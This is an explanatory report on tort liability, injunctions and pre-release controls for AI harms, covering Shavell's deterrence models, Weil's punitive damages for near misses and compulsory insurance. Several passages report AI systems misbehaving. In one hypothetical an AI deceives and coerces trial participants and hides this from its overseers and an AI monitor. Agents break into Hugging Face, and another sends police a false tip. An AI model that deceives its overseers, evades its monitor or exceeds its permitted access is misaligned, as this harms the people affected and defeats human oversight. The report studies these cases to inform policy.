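# Harms that spread faster than any remedy can respond, and which AI risks need controls before release

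## What the law does after a harm, and how timing can defeat it

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and courts decide on it after the harm has happened. It covers car crashes, botched operations and defective products, and in the United States it already covers companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For most accidents, a late remedy is good enough. But some harms are complete or irreversible before a court, a regulator or an online platform can act. The main alternative is a control before release, which is a test, safeguard, limit or approval that applies before a developer makes a system available. Such controls cost money and delay useful products, so it matters which risks need them.

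A court order obtained before publication can still fail if someone else publishes the same information. In 1979, the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article that the government claimed would reveal information about nuclear weapons and help them spread. The judge granted the order, but it bound only that publisher, and the same information came out elsewhere. The order then lapsed, and no higher court ever reviewed it, according to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*. The government dropped its suit and the magazine ran the article, as the encyclopedia entry *Prior Restraint* recounts.

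### What a lawsuit is for

A tort is an act or failure to act that causes a harm for which the law allows a claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for injuries, to deter others from causing them, and to punish. Compensation comes after an injury, but the expectation of having to pay damages can deter people from causing one by making them more careful. Slow courts alone therefore don't show that liability has failed, because a judgment that arrives three years late can still prevent harm if the people who might cause the next accident expect to pay for it.

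Most tort claims rest on negligence, which makes people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, as when a driver kills someone while looking at a phone. The person suing must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two was direct enough, which usually means that a sensible person could have foreseen the result.

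Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Similarly, under products liability, the buyer of a defective product can recover from the seller without proving carelessness, but must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm.

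A winning plaintiff gets damages. Compensatory damages are meant to put the victim back in the position they were in before the harm, so someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house owes $3,000. Courts can add money for pain and suffering and, in exceptional cases, punitive damages.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that all of this applies to AI developers by default, because everyone has a general duty not to carelessly injure other people or their property. In one of its hypothetical cases, researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of computers, and the company may well be liable for poor containment.

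Courts have not settled how far the duty goes. They are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability, and most have declined to treat stand-alone software as a "product". When a criminal misuses a model, the developer's liability depends largely on whether a court thinks the developer could have foreseen the misuse. American states have already split on foreseeability in suits against gun makers. Some harms, such as election interference, are hard to frame as personal injury or property damage. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give tort law a supporting role. If they had to choose between it and regulation for the most capable AI systems, they would probably choose regulation.

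### Stopping a harm that is still going on

Damages don't stop a harm in progress. A court can instead issue an injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something. Since a trial may be years off, a judge can also grant a preliminary injunction that lasts until the case is decided. Bray, in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, describes it as a "hold in place" order that keeps the parties from doing anything in the meantime that would leave the court unable to give a useful remedy.

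Judges don't grant these orders freely. The leading American statement of the test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted limits on the Navy's sonar training off southern California, which they said injured whales and other marine mammals. Under the test, applicants must show that they are likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot make good afterwards, which includes the death of a whale but usually not a lost sale.

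The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that too lenient and required that the harm be likely. It ruled for the Navy, holding that national defence outweighed whatever harm the groups could show. The only argument about timing it accepted was the Navy's. The Court agreed that the Navy did not have to wait until it could no longer train enough forces before challenging the restrictions, because by then it might be too late.

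That word "likely" matters a good deal for new technology. If a system has a one-in-fifty chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the expected loss may be huge, yet on a plain reading the applicant fails because the disaster probably won't happen. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, favoured a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim could make up for a lower probability of harm. The majority's rule leaves improbable catastrophes largely to legislators and regulators.

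When the harm comes from publishing something, American courts add another barrier to preventing it. They presume that a prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that blocks speech in advance, is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has called prior restraint ["the most serious and the least tolerable infringement"](FindLaw) on free speech rights.

FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* quotes the phrase from *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, a case about press coverage of a criminal trial. The suspicion of prior restraint goes back to the English licensing system, which required official approval for anything printed until it expired in 1695. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed judges to bar a newspaper from publishing future "scandalous" issues, and held that punishment after publication was the proper remedy. In 1971, the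 government failed to stop newspapers from printing classified documents on the Vietnam War. At least five justices accepted that some restraint could be lawful, but Justice Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

The court's main objection to a prior restraint, according to Justia, is that it silences a speaker before anyone has properly decided whether the Constitution protects the speech. This objection is strongest against temporary orders, the only ones quick enough to help. Judges do make exceptions, however, and grant preliminary injunctions in copyright and trade mark cases. The law has even allowed some speech to require approval before release, under strict conditions. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a city to license films before their exhibition, and later rulings put the burden of proof on the censor and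 required a prompt decision by a court.

In English law, section 12 of the *Human Rights Act 1998* also forbids a court to restrain publication before trial unless the applicant is likely to show that publication should not be allowed. The Court of Appeal has interpreted "likely" as more likely than not, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW.

### How long each response takes

Response time runs from the start of a harm to the act that stops it. It has three parts: detection (someone notices the harm), decision (someone with authority decides what to do) and action (someone takes down the content, stops the machine or moves the money). A fast response needs all three to be short. If a victim takes a month to learn of the harm, the response takes at least a month, even if a judge then rules within an hour.

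| Response | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt of a system | Software, under a rule that people set earlier | Minutes or less, as a rough order of magnitude |
| Removal of online content | Platform staff or filters | Hours or days, as a rough order of magnitude |
| Preliminary injunction, US federal courts | A judge, before trial | About two months on average from the request |
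| Trial of a larger civil claim, England and Wales | A judge | Median of 55.9 weeks |
| Civil trial, US federal courts | A judge or jury | Median of 33.7 months from filing |

The two-month figure comes from Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions*, which covers more than 12,000 federal orders. Judges refused 63% of the requests outright. In an emergency, an American judge can grant a temporary restraining order sooner, normally for no more than fourteen days. Urgent applications can also be slow. In the trade mark dispute that led to the Court of Appeal's reading of section 12, a company applied for an interim injunction on 21 January 2025, and the application came before the court 99 days later, on 30 April. These dates come from *Decision*, a note on the case by the law firm Shoosmiths.

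Official data on full trials are good. The median civil case that went to trial in the year to June 2026 took 33.7 months to reach trial, up from 28.3 months five years earlier, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court* caseload profile. The U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* and its companion tables for the other circuits show medians ranging from 18.8 months in Eastern Virginia to 73.3 in Eastern California. Waits are shorter in England, where the Law Gazette reports a median of 55.9 weeks for larger claims between April and June 2026, and 41 weeks for small ones.

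Of the 355,243 federal civil cases that closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,462, or about 0.4%, ended at trial, according to the U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. Settlements and dismissals bring the median time from filing to closing down to 6.9 months for all civil cases. That is a better guide to how long a typical lawsuit lasts, but a poor one to how long a victim waits for money, because it includes cases that the plaintiff lost early. All these durations are also counted from the filing of a claim, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the harm, find who caused it and hire a lawyer.

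Much of the wait comes from procedure. *Civil Case Processing in the Federal District Courts* (2009), a study by the legal research institute IAALS of nearly 7,700 cases that closed in 2005 and 2006, found that judges took 48 days on average to rule on a dispute over the exchange of evidence, almost 130 days on a motion to dismiss and 166 on a motion for judgment without trial. Better management could shorten some of this, but IAALS warns that speed alone is not justice, and a court that hears both sides and tests the evidence will never decide in minutes. An automatic halt is quick because people decided in advance what would trigger it. Controls before release likewise let people make decisions before an emergency.

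Delay also slows the development of legal rules. Judges develop tort law through the cases that reach them, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable claims settle first, and a contested one can take years or even decades. AI developers may therefore wait a long time to learn what reasonable care requires of them. But the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can frighten a company into caution without any verdict.

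### Four problems that people run together

People who call a harm "too fast for the law" often mean that it is fast, irreversible, too large to pay for, or caused by someone nobody can identify. Each of these problems defeats a different part of the law, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

An injunction is no use against a harm that is over before a judge can order someone to stop. Damages can still provide a remedy. A road accident takes a second, but tort law deals with road accidents all the time because the victim survives to sue, the driver can be identified and an insurer can pay. Where those conditions hold, the speed of a harm, whether from an AI system or anything else, does not justify a control before release.

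Compensation cannot repair an irreversible harm, meaning one that nobody can undo at any realistic cost. A court can award money for a death or a permanent loss of privacy, but the money restores neither. If the harm is slow, an injunction may still prevent it, and the applicant has to show that the harm would be irreparable. The threat of damages may also still make people careful. The worst case is a harm that is both fast and irreversible, because a court order comes too late to prevent it and money cannot repair it.

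A company cannot pay out more than it has, so once the possible damages exceed its assets, the threat of still larger damages does not make it more careful. Lawyers and economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that judges sometimes widen the gap between the harm and what the company pays by limiting "enormous" liability as unfair. An injunction doesn't depend on the defendant's wealth, so a court may still be able to stop a very large harm that builds slowly and in plain view.

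Victims cannot sue a wrongdoer they cannot identify, so a wrongdoer who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear paying damages. Victims may also not know what caused the harm. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company built the system. Some responses don't require identifying the wrongdoer. A platform can remove a post without knowing who wrote it, and a victim can sometimes sue a company whose carelessness made the crime possible, if the court accepts that the company should have foreseen the crime.

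## When the threat of damages makes people careful

In papers from the 1980s, Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, worked out how careful the threat of damages makes people and what weakens its effect. The size of the harm, the company's wealth and the chance that victims will sue matter more than the speed of the harm.

### How damages lead to the right precautions

Precautions cost money and make accidents less likely. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm:

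*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. More spending on care is worthwhile as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. A factory that could blow up a town should therefore spend more on safety than one that could only break a neighbour's window.

Under strict liability, a company pays for its precautions and for every harm it causes. Its expected costs therefore match society's, and it serves its own interest by choosing the level of care that is best for society. Negligence can produce the same result. As Shavell explains, if courts set the standard of reasonable care at that level, a company pays for no accidents if it meets the standard and for all the accidents it causes if it falls even slightly short. It therefore meets the standard but doesn't exceed it.

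Strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence they must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the defendant took. Negligence does less to limit the amount of risky activity. A driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so the rule gives her no reason to drive less.

### When the company cannot pay

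To account for judgment-proof companies, Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adds the company's assets, *y*, to the model. Under strict liability, the company now minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *y*)

Here min(*h*, *y*) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. Any harm beyond the company's assets drops out of its calculation.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%. The safeguard prevents $900 million of expected harm, eighteen times its cost. A developer with assets of $100 billion would buy it. A developer with $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so the safeguard saves it only 0.9% of that, or $45 million. In expectation, it gains $5 million by skipping the safeguard, and it would need about $5.6 billion in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

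This calculation assumes strict liability. The problem is smaller under negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care isn't liable at all. If a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it frees the $5 billion developer from a 1% chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $50 million. That equals the safeguard's cost, so this developer breaks even, and a slightly richer one would buy the safeguard.

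Limited assets also encourage companies to start projects they should drop. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would never have to pay more than its $100 million. The same problem arises with the AI system. Even with the safeguard, releasing it costs society an expected $150 million, of which $50 million is for the safeguard and $100 million is the remaining risk. The $5 billion developer can leave out the safeguard and expect to pay only $50 million in damages. It will therefore release the system for a profit of $60 million, although society would lose even if the developer bought the safeguard.

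A rich company may also escape paying, because nobody traces the harm to it or no victim thinks a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds the probability *q* that someone sues:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The company's stake, *q* × min(*h*, *y*), is what it can expect to lose once the harm has happened. The table applies the formula to the same $50 million safeguard, assuming that lawsuits succeed whenever the company is liable.

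| Developer's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Stake | Saving from the safeguard | Buys it under strict liability? | Buys it under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $100 billion | $900 million | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 100% | $10 billion | $90 million | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion | 100% | $5 billion | $45 million | No | Breaks even |
| $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion | $45 million | No | Breaks even |
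| $100 billion | 5% | $5 billion | $45 million | No | Breaks even |
| $5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | $22.5 million | No | No |

A $100 billion company with a one-in-twenty chance of facing a lawsuit behaves like a $5 billion company that is certain to face one. Courts could in theory make up for lawsuits that are never brought by multiplying the damages in other cases, as punitive damages can, but larger damages have no effect on a company that would already lose everything it owns.

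### What speed changes

None of these formulas includes how long the harm takes. A $2 billion harm costs a solvent, identifiable company $2 billion whether it takes four seconds or four months, and it justifies the same precautions either way. Liability can therefore still be useful against fast harms.

A harm that spreads too fast for an injunction also leaves no time for mitigation (steps that limit a harm once it has begun), so the same accident does more damage. As long as the developer can pay for that extra damage, the threat of greater liability gives it more reason to avoid a mistake it knows it could not recall.

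The threat of damages can fail to make a company careful enough when the harm could exceed the company's assets. Suppose that a harm starts at $1 million and doubles every three hours. It passes $5 billion after about 37 hours, then reaches about $10 billion after 40 hours and $65 billion after 48. If a developer with $5 billion in assets had a better emergency system that stopped the harm after 40 hours instead of 48, its victims would be spared about $55 billion in harm. The developer would pay the same damages, because it would lose all its assets either way. Companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause, known as judgment-proof companies, can therefore have too little reason to invest in a fast response, as well as too little reason to prevent the accident.

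Fast harms can also be scattered over many people, each of whom loses too little to sue, even if the total is large. Ten million people losing $50 each lose $500 million together. In an example from Shavell, a $1 precaution would cut the chance of a $100 harm from 100% to 1%, but suing would cost the victim $200. The victim won't sue, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution, and society loses $100. If the injurer expected a lawsuit after every accident, it would take the precaution, and the expected cost of care, harm and litigation together would be only $4. Victims can pool their claims in a class action, but Shavell doubts that this is always cheaper than other remedies when millions of people were harmed and the court must measure each person's loss.

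A third thing that weakens deterrence is uncertainty about who caused the harm. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If five developers' models are equally likely to have produced a piece of malicious code, each has a 20% chance of being the source, and no developer pays. The threat of damages then gives none of them a reason to be careful. Some courts have instead made each company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, often using its market share as an estimate. In theory this restores the right incentive, but market share is a poor guide if one company's product is much safer than another's.

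When a harm is irreversible, deterrence depends on whether the court sets damages high enough. Lost lives and ruined beaches have no market price, so courts are likely to misjudge the amount. Shavell notes that damages for death tend to reflect lost future earnings, which makes them low for children and the elderly. He suggests adding a fine paid to the state. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers victims who can affect their own exposure to a risk. When these victims are only partly compensated, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone gives inefficient results, and the best policy may combine it with safety standards.

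### When the money comes late

Slow courts weaken deterrence because a later payment costs less in today's money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, damages paid after eight years cost only 47% as much as damages paid at once. A strictly liable developer with $6 billion in assets would buy the $50 million safeguard to save $54 million in immediate damages. If it expected to pay those damages eight years later without interest, the saving would be worth only $25 million today, and it would not buy the safeguard.

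Eight years is a long wait, and 10% is a fairly high discount rate. At 5%, the same damages would keep 68% of their value. At 10%, they would keep 77% over 33.7 months, the median wait for an American federal trial. Ordinary court delay therefore weakens deterrence, but much less than a shortage of assets can. In the example of the $5 billion developer and the $100 billion harm, the developer could not pay for 95% of the harm and so has no financial reason to count that share.

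If the court adds interest at the company's discount rate, the delay makes no difference to a company that can pay. But interest has no effect on a company that already owes more than it has. For that company, the threat of damages depends on how much money it will have left when the court decides. By then, a start-up may have spent its money or closed, or it may have grown enough to pay the whole judgment.

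### When nobody knows what the law requires

The negligence rule works well in Shavell's model because companies know what courts will count as reasonable care, but companies often don't know this when a technology is new. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) show in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that this uncertainty can make the rule inefficient even if companies are rich and victims always sue.

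The company has to guess where a court will set the standard of care, although its guess is right on average. Taking more care reduces both the expected harm it may have to pay for and the chance that a court will find it negligent. But the company does not count the full harm, because it might escape liability.

The company takes more care than is worthwhile if it knows roughly where the standard lies, because a little extra care makes it almost certain to win in court. If the standard could be almost anywhere, it takes too little, since a little extra care hardly improves its chances. It is also more likely to take too little when further precautions are expensive. In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give car accidents as an example of an area where the standard is well understood, and genetic engineering as one where it is very uncertain.

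Advanced AI is closer to the second example, because a developer's duty of care is still unsettled. The theory therefore suggests that many AI developers will take too little care. But the result also depends on which way developers expect courts to err. A developer that expects angry juries to demand extreme precautions may take too much care.

A minimum safety standard can help when companies take too little care. A company then knows that a court won't accept anything below the minimum. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, this leads the company to take more care than the minimum, so they conclude that regulators should set the minimum below the best level of care when companies also face liability. Regulation would make matters worse if a company were already too careful, because the company would become even more careful.

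Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, point out a gap in the original proof. The damages a company expects to pay if a court finds it negligent may differ from the average over all cases. They repaired the proof by assuming that courts award the average harm expected beforehand, and that whatever shifts the court's view of reasonable care doesn't affect the chance of an accident. They call these assumptions mild, but courts usually try to award the victim's actual loss, so the result is less secure than the original paper implied.

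### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works best when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator could. Shavell's example is a man who cuts down a tree in his garden and hits the neighbour's garage. No public authority knows much about that tree. But an authority may know more than a private company about risks that take medical or ecological expertise to assess. With AI, the advantage is probably split, since a developer knows its own system best but a government may know more about which information would help someone build a weapon.

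Regulation works better than liability when a company couldn't pay for the harm it causes or when victims couldn't trace the harm to the company, because a safety rule applies in either case. Liability usually costs less to run, because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while inspectors have to check careful companies too. The savings are largest when accidents are rare. But each lawsuit is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim.

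Shavell supports this theory by pointing out that it roughly matches existing law. People mostly deal with ordinary accidents between neighbours through lawsuits. Governments regulate dams, explosives, hotel fires and nuclear plants, which can cause more harm than their owners could pay for. He warns against reading too much into the match, since interest groups also shape the law.

The models don't measure how much less careful judgment-proof companies are in practice, and damages may sometimes have little effect even on people who can pay them. About half of American tort litigation concerns car accidents, but Shavell suspects that drivers are careful mainly because they fear injury or criminal punishment. The developer in the worked example above might likewise buy the safeguard for reasons other than damages, such as to protect its reputation, to keep its staff out of prison, or because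 its managers don't want to hurt anyone.

### Why using both can work better

Most dangerous activities are subject to both liability and regulation, and following the rules does not generally protect a company from a lawsuit. Shavell's joint model shows why using both can make sense. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies, so it has to set the same minimum level of care for all of them. Under regulation alone, the best minimum is the right level for a company of average dangerousness, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

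Liability can correct some of this. The most dangerous companies have the most to lose in court, so they may go beyond the required minimum. The regulator can then lower the minimum and spare the safer companies some unnecessary expense.

In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally likely. With regulation alone, the best rule would require companies to spend at least $86.12 on care. The table gives the best minimum when companies also face liability.

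| Companies' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better choice if only one is used | Best minimum if both are used | Companies that the minimum affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

Combining a safety requirement with liability gives the best result when companies have $70,000 or $80,000. When they have $60,000 and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, liability adds nothing to safety because the threat of damages is too weak to make any of them do more than the required minimum. Even these companies stand to lose at least 30% of the harm they could cause, while the AI developer with $5 billion in assets stands to lose at most 5% of a $100 billion harm. This is a strong reason to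 expect a safety requirement to provide most of the protection against harms of this size, if a regulator knows enough to write a good one.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies don't. In his example, companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit. They assume that a hidden factor will add $10,000 to any harm. If they are right, the best minimum for spending on care, alongside liability, is $70. If the factor really adds $20,000, the best minimum rises to $81. If it adds nothing, liability alone makes companies too careful, and the regulator should set no minimum. Regulators can therefore contribute most when companies underestimate the danger.

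The government could also charge a tax equal to the expected harm. In the AI example, the tax would be $1 billion without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The developer with $5 billion could afford either, and would buy the safeguard to save $900 million in tax. But to set the tax, the government would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for the lawsuits that victims do not bring.

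Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, disputes Shavell's explanation of why liability and regulation are both needed. Shavell assumed that courts do not raise damages to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. Schmitz shows that if courts do raise damages for this reason, and every company has the same assets, combining liability with a uniform safety standard is never better than using the better of the two alone. Regulation alone is best when companies' assets are below a certain level, and liability alone is best when they are above it.

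Using both a safety standard and liability is worthwhile again when companies differ in wealth, because the standard controls the poor ones while the threat of damages makes the rich ones do more. AI companies range from start-ups to some of the world's most valuable companies. Schmitz adds that if the standard could vary with wealth, poor companies would face only regulation and rich ones only liability. But he assumes that rich companies have enough assets to cover most of the harm they might cause. If a harm could exceed the assets of every developer, even the richest would need a safety standard.

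## Proposals to make liability reach very large AI harms

A company has no financial reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds what it could pay. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to address this. After a smaller accident, courts could charge developers for having risked a catastrophe. Legislatures could require developers to insure against a catastrophe before release, or an industry or the public could share the cost.

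### Charging developers for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for AI developers and a new use for punitive damages. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that didn't happen. No court could collect full damages after a real catastrophe, so Weil sees the near miss as the only chance to make the developer pay for the risk it ran.

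In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants very ill. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average:

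0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would pay $2.01 billion in total, which a large company can afford.

In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts to ask narrow questions under negligence. When a driver hits a pedestrian, he notes, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. With AI, he thinks a court would ask whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so established techniques may not be enough. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for better ones.

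Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back useful innovation, because developers would bear the cost of accidents but not capture all the benefits of their products. Weil replies that governments should subsidise those benefits directly, and that letting developers escape the cost of their accidents is a poorly targeted subsidy.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims could rarely prove in AI cases. The award in his example is 200 times the compensatory damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. At nine times the compensatory damages, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of what Weil's calculation requires. Weil does have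 a precedent in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. A legislature could stop requiring malice or recklessness, but it could not override a constitutional limit on the amount.

### Whether near misses would come first

For the proposal to work, a near miss has to happen, someone has to notice it, and a victim has to sue. Something like a near miss happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches. The data the agents are known to have taken was fairly harmless, mainly the answers to a test of hacking ability, but agents with this ability might have broken into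 somewhere more sensitive.

OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, but another case took longer to surface. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in old logs. Nobody processed the applications and the police spam filter caught the tip, so there was hardly any harm to sue over. Without an injured victim there is no lawsuit, and so no punitive damages, even if the incident is alarming.

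Near misses can change some decisions even if they rarely reach court. In the earlier example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $50 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%, but the developer gains $5 million by skipping it. Because the developer could not pay for $95 billion of the harm, a court following Weil would charge it $950 million after a near miss if it had skipped the safeguard and $95 million if it had bought it. If the chance of a near miss reaching court is the same either way, a chance of just 0.6% is enough to make the developer buy the safeguard. A higher chance is needed to stop the release itself, whose risks outweigh its benefits even with the safeguard. The developer expects to earn $60 million from the release before paying $50 million for the safeguard and an expected $5 million in ordinary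 damages. The expected cost of the $95 million charge would exceed the remaining $5 million only if the chance of a near miss reaching court were above about 5%.

To charge a developer for the whole risk, courts would have to raise awards to account for the dangerous systems that never cause a minor accident. If a system like the one in the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of revealing its danger in a minor accident, the award would have to rise from $2 billion to $20 billion. Many developers could not pay that, so the original problem of damages too large to collect would return.

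Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers don't expect near misses, though he sees no strong reason to think that near misses will be rare. But he also notes that the system in his example might have done much more harm if it had concealed its deception until it had a bigger opportunity. Such a system would cause no small accidents to sue over, and neither would a computer worm that spread worldwide the first time it escaped.

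The amount also depends heavily on the court's estimate of the risk. The table changes only that estimate in Weil's example.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Total punitive damages | Punitive damages per participant | Multiple of compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 million | 20 |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 |

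Experts on AI risk disagree by more than this. Weil answers that every policy to reduce the risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand because it has seen how a particular system failed. Regulators do have to estimate the risk too, but a much rougher estimate is often enough for them. If a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, a regulator should require it whenever that chance is above 0.01%. The regulator would make the same decision at all three estimates in the table, while the punitive damages vary a hundredfold.

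Weil concedes that developers might also prevent only the small accidents. The company in the example could stop its system from recruiting patients without addressing the system's tendency to deceive. Courts could make the award depend on whether the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely, but they would then have to make a second difficult estimate.

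Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability may discourage a company from investigating or recording its risks, because the records could help someone prove negligence. They suggest that the law could require such investigations or treat them as evidence of care. A $2 billion charge for a near miss would discourage investigation further, because companies find some incidents only by searching their own logs.

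### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. This could help when a developer is too optimistic or doesn't expect any near misses, because it would have to pay a premium for the risk before anything went wrong.

Suppose the law made the developer in the earlier example buy $10 billion of liability insurance. To break even, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million without the safeguard, but only $10 million with it. The $90 million saving would more than pay for the safeguard, even though the policy would cover only a tenth of the possible harm.

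Under Weil's plan, a developer could release a system only if it could afford the insurance or persuade investors to put up enough capital instead. He admits that this is partly regulation. The plan is in effect a control before release, with an insurer deciding whether the system is safe enough.

The insurer must therefore be able to tell safer systems from more dangerous ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums could influence companies more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit. But they note that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and may be unable to insure against unprecedented catastrophes. Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

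*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. It draws on economic theory and past cases from other industries, so it doesn't measure insurance's effect on AI safety. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and fund safety research. But some have set prices too low to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability.

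Trout argues that insurers can contribute most when an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people other than the company's customers. Competition does little to protect these bystanders because, unlike customers, they can't leave a company that sells a dangerous product. People are also bad at judging rare disasters. Insurers might correct other problems in the AI industry too. Developers race for market share, and each has little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can use for free. A serious accident at one company could also damage the reputation of them all.

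Trout recommends a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers. They would have to pay for one another's accidents, so they would have good reason to check on one another. With only one insurer, no developer could switch to a cheaper one that scrutinised it less. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. He thinks the right kind of insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires it, and that a broad requirement covering routine losses would do less good.

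An insurer with so few customers could not spread its risk widely. If five developers each put $5 billion into a mutual insurer, its entire fund would cover only a quarter of a $100 billion harm. Insurance could still make the developers more careful, but the victims of the largest harms would need money from elsewhere.

### Capped liability and compensation funds

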